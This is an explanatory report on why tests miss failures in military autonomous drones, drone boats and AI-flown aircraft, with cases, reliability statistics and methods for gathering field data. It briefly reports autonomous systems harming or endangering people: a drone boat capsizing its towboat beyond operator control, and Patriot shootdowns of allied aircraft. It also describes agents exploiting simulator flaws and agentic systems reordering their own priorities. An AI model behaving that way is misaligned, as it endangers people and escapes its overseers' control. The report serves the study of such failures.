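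BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), was no longer an early prototype at the time of the collision. The U.S. Navy awarded a production contract in July 2024 and demonstrated launches of several GARCs from ships in March 2025. In April, the office that bought them announced a successful demonstration of their control software. These demonstrations showed that the boats could work as planned. The collision involved a different situation, in which one boat stopped in front of another from a different maker. A test team could easily have staged that situation with an old hull as the obstacle, but no public record shows whether anyone did.

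Aerial drones have also run into limits of scale. In September 2025 a commander in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at once during an exercise at Fort Irwin. DroneXL (2026) reports that he got four because of problems with batteries, radio interference and the power supply. The number of pairs of drones that can interfere with each other rises from six with four drones to 861 with 42. The unit also has to charge 42 sets of batteries from the same generators. A company that flies its drones two or three at a time doesn't see these problems.

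### Operators, crews and friendly aircraft

A few weeks before the collision, on 23 June 2025, a drone boat nearly killed a man in a California harbour. Support boats were towing GARCs out to sea to test autonomy software from Anduril and another contractor, L3Harris. One GARC started its engine, overtook its tow boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water.

According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy command responsible said the GARC had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" but did not say whether a person or a machine had sent it. Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomous mode, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed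 to be enabled* (2026).

The software then followed a normally sensible rule, that the drone must keep 80 metres away from every other object in autonomous mode, even though the drone was tied to the towboat. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side on its line until the towboat capsized. It then turned back towards the captain, for reasons that remain unclear. The driver of another towboat put his own vessel in the way, and a third crew pulled out the captain, who had no serious injuries. The episode took three minutes, and the captain had no means of taking control of the drone.

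L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. Manson reports that engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Both changes are simple, which suggests a careful review of the towing procedure could have found the danger beforehand. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, but neither the Pentagon nor the company has publicly linked the pause to the accidents.

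Friendly aircraft can also get in a drone's way. During a demonstration near the end of the exercise at Fort Irwin, five small drones flying as a swarm had to turn back because three Black Hawk helicopters carrying senior Army officials entered the same airspace. Nobody was in danger, but on a battlefield the swarm would have abandoned its mission.

The deadliest failures involving friendly aircraft came much earlier, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

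A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's radio equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly and that batteries had too little information about the surrounding airspace. It also criticised how crews used the largely automatic system, which the Army had trained them to trust. Relying on automation suited a massed missile attack, but in 2003 Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system rarely misclassified aircraft, it had many chances to hit a friendly one.

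John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, put much of the blame on training in his 2017 study *Patriot Wars*. Crews were supposed to supervise the automation, but the Army had not given them enough expertise to recognise when it was wrong. Such a crew adds little protection, even if the rules require a person to approve each shot.

The Defense Science Board noted that the identification equipment's poor performance had been apparent in many training exercises before these shootdowns. In an exercise, though, a wrongly identified aircraft lands safely and the crew can discuss the mistake afterwards. The Army had information about the fault before the war, as it had before Dhahran, and did not act on it in time.

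### Anduril's defence of frequent failure

Anduril replied most fully to these reports in its November 2025 blog post, where it wrote, "We do fail … a lot." According to Chomsky, the company says that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year and that failures are an essential part of the process. It accused reporters of choosing a few incidents and leaving out the context, and said the stories clearly came from its competitors. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors would "fight dirty".

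The competitors' motives matter little here, because Anduril itself confirms most of the main events. Anduril argues more convincingly that a test range is the right place for a crash. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently. Albergotti similarly writes that Anduril is doing very well if the worst criticism is that its products sometimes fail in tests.

This defence works well for one incident in the blog post. Before an Altius demonstration, routine checks at another site showed that a software fault could make the launch tube recoil dangerously. Anduril stopped the demonstration, corrected the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later. Engineers found the fault before it hurt anyone, and nobody had to rely on the drone in the meantime.

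That argument is weaker for the first Ghost drones in Ukraine, because soldiers depended on them in combat. Anduril has not said that these soldiers agreed to take part in a development programme. The company can fairly reply that Ukraine needed equipment urgently and that Anduril's engineers stayed close to the units and kept updating the software. But the figure of "thousands of tests" does not show whether those tests included realistic jamming.

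Two Altius drones crashed during tests in November 2025. One dived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the other spiralled to earth in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters took these details from an Air Force test summary, which is better evidence than an unnamed source's recollection. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed that the demonstration had taken place but would not say more. On the same day, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million.

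By then Anduril had been sending the Altius to Ukraine for more than two years, so testers were seeing crashes in a system already used in war. The drones at Eglin may have been a new version, or launching them from an aircraft may have strained them in ways that use in Ukraine had not. The same fault may also have occurred in Ukraine, where it would be easy to mistake for jamming because the wreck usually lies in enemy territory. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force has published the cause, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

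Prior called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not find out how many of the drone's flights had failed, and a failure rate cannot be calculated from the hours alone. The hours also combine tests, demonstrations and deployments, which probably differ greatly in difficulty.

The Ghost X is better documented publicly, though still incompletely. In January 2025 one spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. A video of the crash appeared on Instagram, and Reuters confirmed the location. Anduril traced the crash to a rotor, tested a repair and returned the drone to the exercise. According to the company, one brigade then flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties.

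Anduril also says the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents than units without the drone, but Chomsky does not explain how this was measured. An Army spokesperson, Major Geoffrey Carmichael, told Reuters that the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold. His comment is more useful than the company's percentage because it identifies a condition that engineers can reproduce.

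The table lists the main cases by cause. The Ghost, the Altius under jamming and possibly the Lancet are the only cases with public evidence suggesting that the fault was discovered in combat, and that evidence does not establish that testing would have missed the fault in any of the three.

| Cause | Case | Place of discovery | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Ghost struggles against jamming, from 2022 | Combat | Unnamed sources; Anduril confirms problems with jamming |
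| Enemy | Altius struggles against jamming, 2023–24 | Combat | Press reports; Anduril confirms early problems |
| Unknown, possibly decoys | Russia apparently withdraws the Lancet's target recognition, early 2024 | Combat | Inference from videos |
| Climate | Bolt-M overheats, July 2026 | Exercise | Named soldiers; Anduril confirms |
| Climate | Drones fail in Hawaii's heat and salt air | Use by a unit in Hawaii | Named sergeant major; models unknown |
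| Terrain | Drones lose their links behind ridges, July 2026 | Exercise | Named soldiers |
| Mechanical fault | Ghost X crashes at Hohenfels, January 2025 | Exercise | Video; Anduril confirms a rotor fault |
| Other machines and scale | More than a dozen boats stop, May 2025 | Test | Press reports; Anduril confirms a software fault |
| Other machines and scale | Two drone boats collide, July 2025 | Test | Video; one unnamed source for the cause |
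| Operators | Drone boat capsizes a towboat, June 2025 | Preparation for a test | Navy statement; Manson's account of the investigation |
| Crews and friendly forces | Patriots shoot down two allied aircraft, 2003 | Exercises, then combat | Defense Science Board; Hawley |
| Unknown | Two Altius drones crash at Eglin, November 2025 | Test | Air Force test summary |

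## Why do tests before deployment miss failures, and what do they find better?

Public records rarely show whether a better test would have caught a particular field failure, but the general reasons tests miss failures are well understood. Testers may leave out the condition that triggers a failure because they did not think of it or could not create it safely. Or they may include the condition, but it causes a failure so rarely that a few hundred trials will probably not show it. Running more trials helps find rare failures, but it will not reveal a failure whose cause is missing from every trial.

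### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator calculates only the effects that its builders put into it. If they left out ice on the propellers, a simulated drone will never ice up, no matter how many winter flights it makes. A simulation of the Patriot that began every engagement with the clock at zero would never have shown the timing error behind the failure at Dhahran.

Tests before deployment can miss a failure because nobody thought to include the conditions that cause it, even if those conditions seem obvious afterwards. In February 2007, six F-22s, which are crewed American fighters, were crossing the international date line when the computers that handled their navigation, fuel and some of their communications crashed. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, citing a retired general's interview with CNN, says the software apparently could not handle the jump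 in time. The pilots got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. Simulating a flight across the date line beforehand would have cost very little. Wood adds that a manufacturer under pressure never to show a failure could have kept its aircraft away from the line, which would have left the fault in place for a war.

The Department of Defense guidebook uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between simulated and real conditions. The gap matters most when developers also train the software in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. If a simulated fighter can turn 5% more tightly than the real one, the agent may learn a manoeuvre that wins only because of the tighter turn, and the manoeuvre will also win in tests run in the same simulator.

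### From simulation to flight in the X-62A

The X-62A offers a rare public comparison between simulation and flight. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it while a safety pilot watches. In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes how four teams of developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not list.

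The teams then changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The flights took place in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, and the teams reprogrammed the software nearly every day, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

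This figure shows how much work followed the move from simulation to flight, but it is not a count of faults. Neither account separates additions from corrections, and many of the new lines probably added abilities, because in the same months the agents progressed from simulated opponents to dogfights against a crewed F-16, first defending and then attacking.

The developer Shield AI says in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and flight did not match one-to-one. Pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company reports that later flights were immediately safer and more precise. The simulator's physics may have been correct in this case, but the simulation had no experienced pilot in the aircraft to object to the approach.

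A later project, Have Remy, gives reason for more confidence in simulation. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations. They randomly varied the conditions so that each agent had to learn to fly many slightly different aircraft, and they hoped the real one would fall within that range. According to Aerospace America, the team developed dozens of agents, tested the best in increasingly realistic simulators, and flew at least five of them in about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The agents mostly flew as expected, and the participants concluded that the skills had carried over to the real aircraft.

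Still, one agent unexpectedly turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A ground simulator can display that manoeuvre but cannot reproduce its physical effect on the crew. Lockheed Martin says its engineers used lessons from flights to update the software and tested the updates within hours (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026).

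However, the missiles in Have Remy were simulated during the flights as well as on the ground. The flights support the claim that an agent can learn to fly in a simulator. They provide little evidence that it would escape a real missile, because they relied on the same kind of assumptions about how missiles behave as the simulations on the ground.

Testers can narrow the gap by replacing simulated parts with real ones, step by step. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in 2026 agents on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights using data from a real infrared sensor. DARPA (2026) announced that by July an agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said that flying agents after training them is critical for checking how the simulator differs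 from flight.

### What a range cannot stage

A test range has real air, dust and radio waves, but it cannot safely reproduce wartime conditions such as enemy jamming. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the Earth, so a modest transmitter can disrupt them over a large area. An airliner at 10,000 metres has a direct line of sight to transmitters on the ground up to about 350 kilometres away. A range therefore has to limit the power, direction and timing of its jammers in ways that an enemy does not.

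Live weapons are similarly hard to test. Testers do not fire real missiles at an aircraft with two people aboard to see whether its software can evade them, and each test of a real interceptor destroys at least the interceptor. A programme with a dozen prototypes also cannot find out what happens when 200 of them share frequencies with several battalions' radios.

Safety rules can also end a test just as it becomes informative. The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. In Have Remy, the crew took back control whenever an agent exceeded the safety limits. This was clearly the right choice with people aboard, but it left the testers without data on the most dangerous moments, so they could not tell whether the agent would have recovered by itself.

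Even a range that can stage every condition may stage them in the wrong proportions. Suppose the drone that gets lost in fog fails on 0.5% of sorties in clear weather and 20% in fog. Its overall failure rate is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of sorties in clear weather and in fog, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in each. On the desert range, with fog on 3% of sorties, the overall rate is 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 20%, or about 1.1%. In the river valley, with fog on 60% of sorties, it is about 12%, eleven times as high.

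Testers who record the weather on every flight can correct for this by recalculating the rate using the valley's proportions of each kind of weather, but only for conditions they have flown in. The Department of Defense guidebook lists weather, terrain, traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces among the relevant factors, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

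Good planning reduces this number considerably, but only for failures with simple causes. Ten factors with ten settings each have ten billion combinations, yet a carefully chosen set of about 120 trials can include every pair of settings, because each trial covers 45 pairs. Those trials will reveal a failure that always occurs in strong wind with a low battery. But they can cover at most 12% of the combinations of three settings, so they will probably miss a failure that occurs only in strong wind, with a low battery, over water.

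### Enemies and unfamiliar inputs

An enemy can also make a failure more common, so a low failure rate in tests is reassuring only if nobody is trying to raise it. Suppose a pattern of shadows that occurs by chance in one scene out of 10,000 makes a vision model overlook a truck. Testers could reasonably treat the fault as minor. But if the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on all its trucks, the model will usually overlook them.

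Wood concludes that military testing is never really complete, since adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine a system. Methods borrowed from civilian industry do not remove this difficulty. Carmakers, for example, seldom have to prepare for an opponent who studies their cars for weaknesses. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that simulation-based testing and other techniques proven in fields such as carmaking still have to be shown to work under contested, adversarial conditions.

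An army may also give a system a new task after testing. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense expects commanders to find new uses for autonomous systems too. Its example is a surveillance aircraft built to navigate by satellite in a minor conflict and later needed in a major war where the enemy blocks the signal. A human crew can improvise then, but an autonomous aircraft has only the capabilities its developers gave it, and the original tests may not have covered the new task.

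Trained models are also harder to test efficiently than hand-written rules. If an air defence system treats anything faster than 300 metres per second as a possible missile, testers can try 299, 300 and 301, plus one other speed on each side to represent the rest. They cannot test a vision model this way, because nobody can identify where its answer changes. It may recognise a truck under a green net and miss the same truck under a white one.

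Tests on stored pictures can hide this weakness. If most of the tanks in a collection are on dirt roads, the model may learn to rely partly on the roads. Test pictures from the same collection will mostly show dirt roads too, so the model will score well on them but may then miss a tank on grass. It may also report a wrong answer with high confidence. Many such models can assign only the labels they learned in training, even when an object fits none of them.

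### Eight assumptions behind established tests

These difficulties grow when software chooses its own intermediate steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that pursue a goal by searching for information, using other software, storing memories and giving tasks to other programs. Command and control means directing forces, for example by assigning units to tasks. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that the practices rely on.

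| Assumption | How an agentic system can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two actions of the same type can have very different consequences |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The system selects its own sources while it runs |
| The connected platforms and tools stay the same | New tools or agents join after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early variation affects every later step |
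| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The system reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | Sensible outputs from separate agents conflict when combined |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Decisions are too opaque or too fast to supervise |

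One of their invented scenarios illustrates the first assumption. A system proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups actions by type would class both as unit transfers and might test only the harmless one.

Richard and colleagues inferred the difficulties from descriptions of test methods and of agentic systems, supplemented by about a dozen interviews. They did not run an experiment, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also exclude rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so their conclusions do not transfer directly to a drone with fixed software, which, for instance, keeps no memories that could change its behaviour from week to week. They do not regard testing as hopeless,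 and suggest that testers make narrower claims, such as that a system works within a stated set of missions.

### How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

Even a perfectly realistic test may be too short. If a drone has a probability p of failing on each sortie, and the sorties are independent, the chance of no failures in n test sorties is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers who see no failures in n sorties can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, p. A common choice is the 95% bound, which is the failure rate at which a drone would have a 5% chance of completing all n sorties without a failure. It is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean sorties, the testers can say only that the drone probably fails on fewer than 1% of sorties. The true rate may be far lower, but they would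 need 3,000 clean sorties to claim a rate below 0.1%.

The same formula gives the chance of discovering a particular failure mode. If the mode occurs with probability p on each sortie, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sorties is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the failure mode occurs | Chance of seeing it in 200 sorties | In 3,000 sorties | In 30,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 sorties | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
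| Once in 1,000 | 18% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 10,000 | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| Once in 100,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 26% |

A test programme of 200 drone flights will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 flights. An army that flies 1,000 of these drones once a day each completes 30,000 flights in a month and will probably see it. So even testers who do everything right can miss a failure that units find soon after they receive the drone.

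Fixing the failures that tests reveal may also do little to reduce the failure rate. Suppose a drone has 1,000 failure modes that each occur once in 100,000 sorties. Together they cause a failure on 1% of sorties, and 200 trials will reveal about two of them. If engineers fix both perfectly, 998 remain, and the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.998%. If another drone fails just as often but always for the same reason, it will also fail about twice in 200 trials, but fixing that one fault will eliminate the failures.

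Testers can distinguish these two drones by checking whether failures repeat. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of failure modes seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next sortie will show a new one. If 12 modes each appeared exactly once in 500 sorties, that chance is about 12/500, or 2.4%.

If each of the 12 modes appeared on a different sortie, then 12 of the 500 sorties showed a failure that no other sortie did. If a sortie picked at random from the 500 had come last, it would have shown the testers something new only if it was one of those 12, and the chance of that is 12/500. The next sortie should have about the same chance of showing a new failure. The estimate is rough, since luck could easily have produced 8 or 16 such modes, which would give 1.6% or 3.2%. It also doesn't predict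 whether the next new failure will be a harmless restart or a crash.

All these calculations assume independent trials under fixed conditions, which real tests seldom achieve. If none of the X-62A's 27 intercepts had failed and all were independent, the exact upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. But the intercepts took place on only eight flights, and those on the same flight shared the same weather, aircraft and software. If a fault depends on something that changes only between flights, the testers have eight independent trials, and the bound rises to 31%. Changing the software between flights weakens the evidence further, because a flight without failures on an earlier version does not count fully for the current one. If the trials leave out jamming, the bound does not apply where there is jamming.

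Testing whether a system almost never fails can take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered the standard for the most critical software in civil aircraft, roughly one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers running day and night about 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular way around the problem, running several separately written programs and letting them outvote a faulty one. The reliability calculation works only if the programs fail independently, and proving that they do would again take far too much testing.

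Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who initially knows nothing about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another x hours without failing is t/(t + x), so the chance that it will run for another t hours is only 50%. The observer can justify greater confidence only with strong evidence from other sources, such as a long record of very similar systems.

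Most drones don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. For a cheap scout, a failure rate below 1% may be good enough, and testers can afford the 300 flights needed to check it. Weapons that share the sky with friendly aircraft must be much more reliable. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one shootdown for every 20,000 sorties. At that rate, the Army would have needed about 60,000 test flights by friendly aircraft to have a 95% chance of seeing one such error. Many of the wartime sorties never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher, and these figures give only a rough scale. Testers can learn much faster by counting wrong identifications, which happen far more often than shootdowns.

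### What tests find better

By the same arithmetic, testing works better than field use once somebody suspects a cause, because testers can create the suspected condition. Suppose a drone's radio link drops during the last seconds of one landing in 5,000, and half of those landings end in a crash. The drone will crash from this cause once in 10,000 sorties on average, so its users would need about 30,000 sorties for a 95% chance of seeing such a crash. Testers who cut the link on purpose at that moment would need only five landings for a 97% chance.

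Testers can repeat a failed drone landing, changing one thing at a time, until they find the cause. They know exactly when the link failed and where the drone was, whereas soldiers may have only a missing drone and a guess about jamming. Good records are therefore part of a test's value. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for flight tests of an AI autopilot, lists a failure to store flight data as a hazard, partly because pilots would have to accept the risk of flying the test again.

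The Department of Defense guidebook describes an established technique for deliberately making software fail, called "failure path testing". Testers feed the software invalid data, cut its network connection, exhaust its memory or make two processes compete for the same resource. They then check whether it reports the error and recovers, or at least fails in a controlled way. Once they have automated such a test, they can repeat it after every change to the code. According to the guidebook, mapping every possible path to failure can be difficult, especially in complex systems.

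Simulation can also run far more trials than a test range can. If a sortie lasts half an hour, 30,000 sorties take 15,000 hours, or about six days on 100 computers. Some autonomous software works properly only at normal speed, so testers may have to add computers instead of running the simulation faster. Search programs can then look for conditions where a small change causes a large change in behaviour, and the team can use its few real flights to test those conditions. Simulated sorties will reveal rare combinations of effects, but only if the builders included those effects in the simulation.

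Testers can also approach dangerous states with protection in place. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested software that keeps an aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force. The software continually predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would keep the aircraft within those limits. While the predicted margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As it shrinks, the software blends in more of the backup manoeuvre by raising a number λ from 0 (full pilot control) towards 1 (full override).

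Over five flights of the X-62A, pilots flew 14 test scenarios. In some, they deliberately tried to make the aircraft exceed its limits, but the software kept it within them every time. This is fairly strong evidence that the software can handle those particular attempts, because the pilots targeted the weakness it was supposed to remove. Fourteen successes on ordinary flights would be little evidence about rare failures. Units in the field would rarely test an aircraft's limits so methodically, and it would be undesirable for them to do so.

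### A hazard analysis before the first flight

Some failures can be found without flying. In July 2023 the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks, a type of trained model. Before the flight, a team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangers (Bowers and Thomas, 2024, *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*).

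STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people. For each command in the diagram, they ask what would happen if it was missing, wrong, badly timed, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these faults could arise.

Bowers and Thomas illustrate the method with an autonomous aircraft landing with little fuel. The aircraft measures a strong sideways drift at altitude, interprets it as a crosswind on the runway and aborts the landing. The operator has a report of calm air on the ground and expects the aircraft to land, so does not order a forced landing. When the operator requests another landing, the aircraft aborts again. The aircraft may run out of fuel even though every component works as its engineers intended, so testing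 each component separately would not reveal the problem.

For the XQ-58A, the analysts assumed that the neural network might do anything at any time and asked whether the protections around it would cope. One protection cut excessive commands down to a permitted size, but it checked each command separately, so it would not stop a dangerous combination of commands or a series of growing swings. Another switched off the neural network if, for example, the aircraft flew too low or too slowly. The team could not easily change these thresholds, so it could test this protection only by taking the aircraft to its real limits.

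The remote pilot's display was also misleading. It showed whether the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but the agent was not always in control in that mode. Confusion over modes is a realistic danger, as became clear later, in 2025, when a drone boat capsized its towboat.

In total, the analysis found 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures, according to the Department of Defense guidebook. The team did this work after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, which had therefore missed the issues or left them unresolved. The three analysis sessions took 11 days, including training, a small effort compared with losing an aircraft.

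The count of 50 calls for some caution because nobody flew the aircraft without the changes, so we can't know how many of the issues would have caused an accident. Thomas also helped write the standard handbook on STPA, so he is not a neutral judge of it. According to the guidebook, results vary widely with the skill of the analysts. Because the aircraft's design was already fixed, the team had to work around some weaknesses with extra procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". They recommend doing the analysis during design, when engineers can still change the machine.

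## How is data gathered from systems in use?

A combat unit lacks the tracking instruments of a test range, so its only evidence of how a drone performed is the drone itself, if it comes back, and what the crew saw on a screen. Engineers who want to learn from field use must therefore decide beforehand what the drone will record and how the record will reach them. They can choose among several methods, but each misses some failures.

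### Recorders and live telemetry

An onboard recorder saves measurements such as tilt, battery voltage and motor commands to a memory card. If a scout drone saves 50 values 50 times a second, at four bytes each, a half-hour flight produces 18 megabytes. A card that weighs less than a gram can hold the data from thousands of these flights. High-definition video of the same flight takes up about 1.1 gigabytes if compressed to five megabits per second, and about 336 gigabytes if uncompressed.

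These measurements help engineers find mechanical and electrical faults. If a motor received a command for full power and the drone still tipped towards that side, engineers know to check the motor and rotor. But someone has to recover the card. Airliners carry armoured recorders that survive crashes, but these weigh several kilograms, nearly as much as a whole Bolt-M, the attack drone that overheated at Fort Irwin. A successful attack also destroys the drone's recorder. If the enemy finds an intact card, the log may reveal the launch point and so the crew's position. Makers can encrypt the log or have the drone erase it, but erasing it also leaves their own engineers without the data.

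Recording can interfere with the system. US commanders refused recorders for their Patriots in 1991 because they feared the recorders would cause shutdowns. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, monitoring a system's software while it runs usually takes some computing power. A small drone may need that power to fly and recognise targets.

Telemetry is similar data that the drone sends by radio during the flight, so it is still available if the drone is lost. The main drawback is the bandwidth it uses. A 50-byte report of position, battery and mode, sent twice a second, needs less than one kilobit per second, while the compressed video needs about 6,000 times as much. The enemy can also use each transmission to locate the drone.

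Telemetry often stops just when engineers need it. If a jammer cuts the link and the drone hits a tree 40 seconds later, the record is missing those 40 seconds. A ridge or a broken antenna would leave the same gap. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, so a jammer cannot cut the link. The cable can carry full video until impact, but the spool adds roughly a kilogram for every ten kilometres.

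### What the software perceived and decided

Flight measurements can show that a drone turned left, but often not why it did. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools inside the software that record the drone's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Developers can use these tools in tests and in operation.

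Suppose the scout drone reports a farm tractor as a tank. The platoon would receive the same false report whether the fault was in the vision model, the camera or other software, but the record can help engineers tell which. If it contains a clear picture of the tractor that the model labelled a tank with a score of 0.91, the model probably needs more training pictures of tractors. If the picture is blurred, engineers should check the camera. If the model labelled the tractor correctly, there is a programming error somewhere between the model and the radio.

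This kind of recording needs extra engineering and specialised staff, and it can produce more data than anyone has time to analyse. It may also leave a trained model's behaviour unexplained, because the record can show the score of 0.91 but not which features of the tractor produced it. Developers have separate techniques for explaining such results, known as explainable AI. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's AI centre, called explainable AI "essential" in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, because it lets a system justify the action it proposes. But the justification can be wrong, so engineers still need the original picture.

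A drone usually cannot keep every picture, so its designers have to choose which moments to save. Safety software that takes over when the drone nears a limit, like the kind tested on the X-62A, can also mark the moment for later study. This would record a near-collision but not a missed tank, because flying past a tank does not make the software take over. To catch missed targets, designers also need the drone to save some pictures at random for a person to search.

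### Video and crew reports

An attack drone cannot film the result of its own strike. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes two videos of one attack in April. The first cut out as the attack drone reached a Russian soldier, and the second, filmed afterward by a surveillance drone, showed his body. Using a second drone requires another crew and another radio channel, but its video is much better evidence of the result than the attack drone's last frame.

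Video rarely shows why a system failed. If the picture freezes, the cause could be jamming, a hill or a loose connector. The operator may also see a more heavily compressed picture than the onboard model received, so an analyst watching the recording cannot be sure what input the model had. Video can also be a security risk. "Walrus", a developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, is quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* as saying that the images could expose areas of operations, tactics and targeting.

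Crew reports add information that sensors do not measure, such as what the crew was trying to do or why it decided not to launch. The reports need no equipment on the drone, but they take time to complete. Ukrainian units used to report their drone flights on two forms, 5.31 and 5.32, which took several hours after heavy fighting, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. A crew also cannot report what it did not notice, and may not know whether a lost drone was jammed or had a software fault.

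### Failure reports, wreckage and visiting engineers

A formal failure reporting system gives each failure a number and a standard description so that engineers can compare it with others. American troops can report defective equipment on a Product Quality Deficiency Report, which has fields for the item's serial number, how long it had been operating when it failed, and the circumstances. Engineers can use serial numbers to trace ten failures to one production batch, and operating times to find a fault that grows with hours of use, as the Patriot's did.

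The form adds no weight and needs no radio link, but it is slow and depends on somebody recognising a failure. It also suits hardware better than trained software, because a soldier can send back a cracked propeller, but there is no broken part to return when a vision model misses trucks at dusk. The reports are sensitive, because a list of a weapon's known faults would be very useful to an enemy.

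Wreckage can show burnt wiring, a broken rotor or damage from gunfire, and a memory chip may survive the crash. But data held only in temporary memory is lost when the power fails, including most of what the software was calculating. People may also be killed trying to recover the wreckage. Attack drones and many scout drones come down on the enemy's side, where enemy forces can study them instead.

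Ukraine studies Russian wreckage in the same way. By October 2026, its Ministry of Defence had received more than 650 applications to register on TrophyLab, a web portal for research on captured equipment, according to The Ukrainian Tribune's *Nearly 400 foreign companies apply for access to Ukraine's database* (2026). The portal does not cover Ukraine's own lost drones, but it can help explain why they were lost. For example, developers could learn which frequencies a captured jammer blocks and then test their radios against it.

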